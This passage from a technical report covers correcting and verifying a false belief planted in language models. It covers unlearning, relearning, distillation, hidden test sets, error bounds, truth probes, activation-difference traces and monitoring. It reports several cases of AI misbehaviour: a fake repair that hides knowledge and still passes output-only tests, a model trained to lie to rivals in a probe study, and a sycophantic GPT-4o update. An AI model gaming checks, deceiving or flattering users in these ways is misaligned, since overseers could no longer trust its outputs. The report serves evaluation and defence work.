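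The effect of wording probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on whether the forgotten answer is true. A customer's bread recipes could restore a phrase that unlearning suppressed, whatever number used to follow it. The results also apply more directly to a rare drug dose than to a cake temperature, because the model may have no true belief about the dose to compete with the false one.

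Whether a removed belief returns depends largely on whether the repair supplied a correct answer. Counter-training supplies one, but unlearning usually doesn't. Min and colleagues tested a treatment similar to counter-training, training the classifier on images that contained the real trigger and had the correct labels. Attack success rates in those models stayed low even after the retraining that revived the backdoor in the others. The treatment had also moved the weights further from the faulty model's. But the researchers had to know the exact trigger, whereas a false belief about cakes can affect recipes, software and budgets in ways that no one has listed.

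The evidence on whether corrected falsehoods return is encouraging but limited. The two larger models that Tian and Rizoiu corrected did not go back to the false answers after further training on other subjects. But their smaller corrected models preferred the truth by a much narrower margin than clean models did, so less new training might be enough to reverse them. The researchers did not give corrected, faulty and clean models the same amount of new training on the falsehood, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

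For most false beliefs, accidental return through a product update, a customer's finetuning or compression is a greater concern than deliberate restoration. Someone who wants a weapon recipe has a reason to reverse unlearning, but few people want a chatbot to give baking advice that burns cakes. A propagandist with access to the weights could plant a falsehood directly, without relying on traces of an old one.

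### Defences

Retraining without the false documents gives the best protection, because the new model has no traces of them for later training to strengthen. It can still learn the false claim from later data, as quickly as any other model that was never trained on it.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can make removed knowledge much harder to relearn if the imitator starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues first used standard unlearning to suppress Korean in a small bilingual model, then trained a fresh model to imitate it on ordinary text. The fresh model behaved much like the original unlearned model but relearned Korean far more slowly. In some tests, it was nearly as slow as a model trained on data with the Korean filtered out. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

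To save computing, they also tried damaging the repaired model instead of starting afresh:

new weight = (1 − α) × repaired weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2, the damage step changes a weight of 0.50 to 0.212. A larger α erases more of the old model but requires more training afterwards. The damaged model then learns to imitate the repaired one. At its strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60–80% of the computing and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

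That would still be extremely expensive for a leading model. The approach makes most sense for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller product and can repair the large one first. The Korean experiment used a model with only about 100 million weights, and all the experiments removed a skill or a field of knowledge, so success with a single false fact in a leading model is an inference. The repair also has to be thorough before distillation starts, because if the large model still writes oven software that heats cakes to 450°F, the small one can learn to do the same.

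An easier precaution is to vary the wording of the forget set. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forgotten questions before unlearning, similarly worded text no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps. The model also lost less of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 0.41 for matching the right answers about the other authors, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

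To keep routine updates from restoring the false belief, the developer can filter each new collection of data before training, since it already knows the claim and many of the sites that carry it. It should filter by content as well as by source, because Slocum and colleagues found that a document's apparent authority had little effect on whether a model believed it. Adding some of the corrective documents to every later round of training should also help keep the right answer in place. Edits are more likely to need repeating, and it is safest to make them after the last round of finetuning.

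A developer that hosts the model can control who finetunes it and inspect the training files they upload. It can refuse files that repeat the false claim, but it can't reasonably refuse every file with familiar wording, because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, such text looks harmless and rejecting it would frustrate ordinary customers. A more practical rule is to let the customer finetune the model, then ask the model about the known falsehood before releasing it. The developer can also test the compressed version that customers use.

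None of these controls works once people have downloaded the weights. A user can finetune or compress the model without telling anyone, and may unknowingly undo the repair. To prepare for this, the developer can choose a repair that survives finetuning and compression, publish compressed versions it has tested, and list the corrected claim in the model's documentation so that users can check their own copies. For a rare drug dose, even a model retrained from scratch could pick up the error from a few bad documents, so a hospital running its own copy should keep checking doses against an official label.

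## How to verify that a repair worked

When a developer says a model no longer believes that cakes bake at 450°F, they are making several claims, and each needs its own test.

| Part of the claim | Test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model asserts the truth | Open questions in new wordings and in every language the product serves | The correct figure |
| It doesn't use the falsehood | Tasks such as oven programs and bakery budgets | A reference model or a stand-in for one |
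| The result holds under challenge | Arguments for 450°F, and texts whose error the model has to find | The reference model's replies to the same challenges |
| Other abilities are intact | General tests, and questions about pizza | The faulty model, question by question |
| The belief doesn't return too easily | A little further training on false documents | The speed at which the faulty and reference models learn them |

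Slocum and colleagues challenged planted falsehoods by warning models that someone had just finetuned them on something false. This test needs some care with a repaired model, because its latest training taught it the truth. If the model returns to 450°F after the warning, the correction was probably shallow. But the warning might also make a sound model doubt a correct figure, so the reference model should receive it too.

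A model that never changes its mind has a different fault. It should still accept a new official label for a drug.

### Keeping the questions hidden

A repair can succeed on the wordings its makers used and fail on others, as Yang and Yeung found with invented facts. After repairs that looked adequate on familiar wordings, the models still gave the removed facts, when reworded, about 17 times the probability of facts they had never learned (a gap of 2.82 on the log scale). For methods that train on particular phrasings, such as gradient ascent and NPO, tests with new wordings showed that 77–87% of the repairs were incomplete.

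They therefore used separate sets of sentence patterns for teaching the facts, removing them and evaluating the result. They sealed another set and scored it only once. They plan to publish a cryptographic hash of that set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the questions.

A developer could copy this by having one team make the repair and another write the questions. The repair team can learn that the model failed on oven programs, but shouldn't see the questions it failed. Each new attempt needs fresh questions, because a team that keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same 300 has tuned the model to those questions. The testers should also search the corrective documents for close copies of their questions.

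### What no failures in 300 questions means

Suppose the repaired model answers 300 independent questions without once using 450°F. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. For n questions without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Questions without a failure | 95% upper limit | Errors still possible per million questions |
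|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect score on 300 test questions can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors a day if users ask a million relevant questions a day. The true rate may be far lower. A model with an error rate of 0.1% would make 1,000 errors a day and still pass all 300 questions about 74% of the time. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%.

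The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of the ones users will ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as a sample from a much larger unseen population. The US standards agency NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. Testers tend to write simpler questions than users ask. A tester might ask how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake, while a user might ask for a birthday cake recipe for twelve that works in an oven with a broken thermostat. Where privacy rules allow, testers should draw questions at random from real use. They can also choose difficult questions to find faults, but should keep these in a separate set because they can't be used to estimate the error rate in real use.

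Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller's example is MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the links between translations nearly doubled the standard error, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, a similar adjustment tripled the standard error. If a cake test has 30 questions, each in ten languages, and the model tends to get a question right in all ten or wrong in all ten, the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

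Testing several uses of the belief separately requires a further adjustment. With 300 questions each for recipes, oven programs, budgets, Hindi and Spanish, every group could have a 1% limit. For all five limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99% confidence, which raises each limit to about 1.5%. If the grading software misses one failure in ten, a 1% limit from 300 questions also rises, to 1.1%. Testers can estimate that miss rate by including answers they know are wrong.

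Miller also advises against getting steadier scores by lowering the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At temperature zero, the half-finished cake repair would pass every time, so the test should use the same temperature as the product.

### Estimating rare errors

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can measure how likely a test question is to produce an unwanted answer, even if it hasn't produced one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then used the ten riskiest questions to forecast how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

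The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p for the worst question by a constant, where p is the probability of the false answer. Suppose the worst of 100 cake questions produces "450" with probability 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the constant is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 three more times gives 2.9 for the worst of a million questions, or a probability of about 5%.

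When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. The method still assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users ask.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs on given prompts by first making it common. Their method combines the next-word probabilities of the models before and after finetuning:

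log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) − constant

One method for estimating how often a finetuned model fails uses a parameter, α, that gives the finetuned model at −1, the original model at 0, and an exaggerated version of the original at higher values. Researchers sample about 1,000 answers at a value of α where failures are frequent, measure how quickly the probabilities of the failing answers change with α, and use this to estimate the failure rate in the finetuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

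A repaired belief should be easier to amplify, because the faulty model already gives the wrong answer often. If the faulty model answers "450" 80% of the time and the repaired model does so once in 10,000 answers, a blend halfway between them would produce it roughly 2% of the time. Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method on failures such as insecure code, so applying it to beliefs is an extrapolation. The method also needs the full word probabilities of both models, which API customers rarely have.

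### Checking that other abilities survived

To detect damage, the developer should give the faulty and repaired models the same general questions and compare their answers one by one. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With a standard error of 1 percentage point for each model and no correlation, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, which would hide a one-point loss. A repaired model usually answers much as it did before. If r is 0.9, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points, and a one-point loss stands out.

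### What a truth probe can add

If a truth probe still rates 450°F as true after the model has learned to say 350°F, the developer has good reason to investigate further. A probe result that favours 350°F is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the probe may be measuring something other than truth.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated one such confusion with a game in which a model had to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer was also the one the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those cases could have learned to detect either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, this probe ranked the rival cases almost exactly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, so the true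 number was still readable in the model's activity.

After a repair, a probe that ranks 350°F as the true baking temperature could be detecting either the truth or the answer that training just rewarded, since the two are the same. Tests where they differ could separate them, such as asking the model to play a baker who insists on 450°F. A probe that detects truth should still rank 350°F as true there.

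Retraining the probe for each model can also change the result. Jayabahu tested a Llama model under different system prompts without changing its weights. Under one prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on the rival cases, while a probe kept from another prompt scored 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally cases. To compare a model before and after a repair, a developer should therefore try one fixed probe on both versions. Because the repair changes the weights, the developer must first check that the probe still works on unrelated statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which a probe trained on plain text still scored 0.92 and 0.99 on two models in chat format.

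The same paper warns that truth probes may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is. Counter-training makes "350" more likely, so it could improve the probe's reading without changing what the model treats as true. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes probably detect the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. That overlap is large for baking a cake but may be small for the dose of a rare drug. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that finetuning a belief into a model doesn't make the belief easier to verify, because the model may still be playing a role or answer differently in another context.

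### Traces of the old belief or of the repair

Comparing two models' internal activity can reveal what one of them recently learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts, including the one about cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in a middle layer over the first few tokens:

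δ = average of (activity after finetuning − activity before)

They translated δ into words and added it to the finetuned model's activity while the model wrote. Although the web texts were unrelated to baking, the cake models produced words such as "culinary" and text resembling baking manuals. An AI agent that had these results and could ask each pair of models five questions identified the broad subject of the finetuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

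A missing trace proves little, however. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting on finetuning documents that all shared one subject. Adding one ordinary text for every ten of these documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. Corrective training usually includes an equal amount of ordinary text, so it might leave almost no trace for this method to find.

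In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found traces even in such mixtures by comparing the scores that two models give to possible next words. Their method lists the words whose scores rose most at each point in ordinary text, then counts how often each one recurs. One of their models had learned false claims about cakes and about comments in computer code. Its recurring words fell into groups for baking, coding and fragments in capital letters. The fragments matched the headings of the machine-written documents.

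That third group shows that a trace may have little to do with what the model believes. If a developer repairs the faulty model by training it on accurate baking documents, then compares the models from before and after, words about cakes and ovens will probably appear because the repair was about baking. The same words would appear after training on documents that give the false temperature of 450°F. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that weight differences reveal unlearned subjects as well as learned ones, so unlearning can also leave a trace.

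Comparing the faulty model with the repaired one is better for finding side effects than for finding traces of the old belief. If the differences after a repair to baking advice include words about medicine, they are worth investigating. To look for the old belief, the developer could put a reference model through the same repair and compare it with the repaired model, so that traces of the repair mostly cancel out. This is a proposal, and any remaining difference could still be harmless. The developer should also compare two models that ought to match, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does, to check that the method doesn't report differences where none exist.

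### Certifying a repair without a reference model

Yang and Yeung asked whether a test could certify, without a retrained reference, that a model had lost some facts. They tried nine small models with five random seeds each, for 45 cases and 820 attempted repairs. They also built the references so they could check the tests against them.

Their main test compares the removed facts with similar invented facts that the model never learned. For each fact, in wordings that no training used, it calculates

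Δ = log p_original(fact) − log p_repaired(fact)

where the original is the model before it learned any of the facts. If Δ is clearly lower for the removed facts than for the never-learned ones, the repair has left something behind. Using the original model corrects for facts that were more probable from the start.

The test needs enough facts for comparison. With m removed facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, that minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014. But when 20 repairs are tested at once, a convincing rejection needs a p-value of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so a test with four of each could never reject a repair, even a useless one. Yang and Yeung compared four removed facts with 16 never-learned ones, which lowered the minimum to 1/4,845.

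On the sealed questions, this test rejected the unrepaired model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. It is much less informative about the repairs it accepts, since only 28% of them were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it.

Fixed pass marks for damage did much worse. The retrained reference met all the requirements in only one of the 45 cases. Even the unrepaired model, which had learned the facts it was supposed to keep, failed the pass mark for keeping them in 41 of them. Anyone setting a pass mark should first check that a good model can reach it.

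Yang and Yeung then reset the pass marks to match the reference model's performance, allowing for variation between retraining runs. At least one repair passed the new standard in 15 of the 45 cases. However, the standard requires a reference model, and 29 of the 38 repairs that passed came from the model family whose retraining runs varied most, where the standard was loosest.

Researchers also tested a fake repair that subtracted 10 from the model's scores for the answers it was meant to forget. This makes those answers about 22,000 times less likely relative to others but leaves the knowledge intact. In 12 of the 45 cases, the fake repair passed every test that relies only on the model's outputs. Inspecting the model's internals would expose it, and so would relearning, because the suppressed knowledge returns at once.

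The test wrongly rejects successful repairs when even a model retrained without the removed facts can guess them. It rejected every repair on a benchmark of invented authors, and it might also reject a perfect repair of the false 500 mg dose.

A developer without a reference model can show that a repair failed, but can't certify that it fully undid the training. The experiments behind this conclusion used models with at most 1.7 billion weights and removed four facts at a time. They also tested only whether the facts had been removed, so a model that passed might still fail to give 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake.

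A successful test on one model doesn't show that the same repair will work on a model with a different training history. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, finetuned copies of the same models on four datasets in different orders, then unlearned one dataset with identical settings. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted replies by 7.9 when the model had learned them first, and by 0.2 when it had learned them last. For a simple linear model, they proved that gradient ascent drives two copies trained in different orders further apart with every step, so at most one can stay close to a model retrained without the unwanted data. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, the data to be unlearned.

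### Stand-ins for the reference model

An earlier checkpoint is the easiest to get substitute for a model that never saw the bad recipes, but it also differs from the repaired model because of ordinary later training. False temperatures that nobody planted can be used to measure that difference. For example, "450" for cakes might be three times as probable in the repaired model as it was at the checkpoint. If the unplanted errors have also become about three times as probable, later training in general explains the rise. If they haven't changed, the bad recipes are the more likely cause.

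When the error runs all through the pretraining data, the developer can train two small models on a sample of it, one with the false documents and one without. A test that gives the same results for both is unlikely to help with the full model. The model trained without the false documents also shows whether a model would guess the falsehood anyway, and the developer can practice the repair on the other one. But a large model may draw conclusions that a small one can't, so success at small scale doesn't show that the oven programs and budgets are right.

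*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting the reference model, the tester's level of access and the number of attempts for any test of whether removed knowledge can return. It also recommends making the same changes to the reference model as to the repaired model. For example, a compressed cake model should be compared with a compressed reference model.

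### A test plan for each level of access

There is no standard procedure for verifying that a false belief has been corrected. Consistent practices are only beginning to emerge even for ordinary evaluations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The plan below is a proposal, and some of its steps draw on published practice.

| Step | API customer | Company with the weights | Developer |
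|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Save the faulty answers | Also save the faulty weights and the original download | Also save checkpoints and the false documents |
| Repair | Correct the prompt or add a trusted source | Edit or counter-train | Choose any method, including rollback |
| Hidden tests | Questions, tasks and arguments | Add relearning and probes | Add a reference model or a small pair |
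| Staged release | Give the correction to a few users | Release the compressed version to a few users | Start with staff, then a small share of traffic |
| Monitoring | Check answers and watch for model changes | Check answers | Check answers across products |
| Retest | When the supplier changes the model | After any finetuning or compression | After every update |
| Rollback | Restore the last prompt or model version that passed | Restore earlier weights with a correcting prompt | Do the same for every customer |

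The API customer can verify only that the product gives the right answers with the correction in place. A company with the weights can use the original download as its reference if that version gives 350°F. All three should ask the faulty model the baseline questions several times, so that they don't mistake normal variation in its answers for an effect of the repair.

A staged release catches a fault only if someone measures that fault. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that tests before release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. A wrong baking temperature would be even easier to miss,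 since users may like a fluent recipe until they bake the cake. Developers should therefore check the first users' conversations for cake recipes that call for temperatures above, say, 425°F.

### Monitoring and rollback

Suppliers sometimes change a model without telling their customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API services from ten providers over more than four months. In each check, the researchers requested the probabilities of a single token, and they compared each day's readings with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

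A customer could adapt this by asking the same cake question every hour and recording the probabilities of "350" and "450". For services that don't reveal probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a low-cost test that uses only the model's answers. A detected change is a good reason to rerun the hidden tests, though it doesn't mean that the false belief is back. These checks can miss small changes, so the customer should also retest on a fixed schedule.

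Developers should decide what will trigger a rollback before they release the repair. Suppose the first stage covers 10,000 cake questions a day, and the checking software wrongly flags about one good answer in 10,000. A trigger of five flags in a day would cause a false alarm about once in 270 days. If the model gave the wrong temperature in 0.1% of answers, the software would raise about ten more flags a day, which would almost always trigger a rollback on the first day. If the repair concerns a drug dose, one confirmed error should stop the release. Developers should also set separate triggers for a drop in general ability and for a change in which dangerous requests the model refuses.

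Rolling back a repair restores the old weights and the false belief they contain. The developer should keep the correcting prompt and output check that protected users before the repair, and switch them back on along with the old weights.
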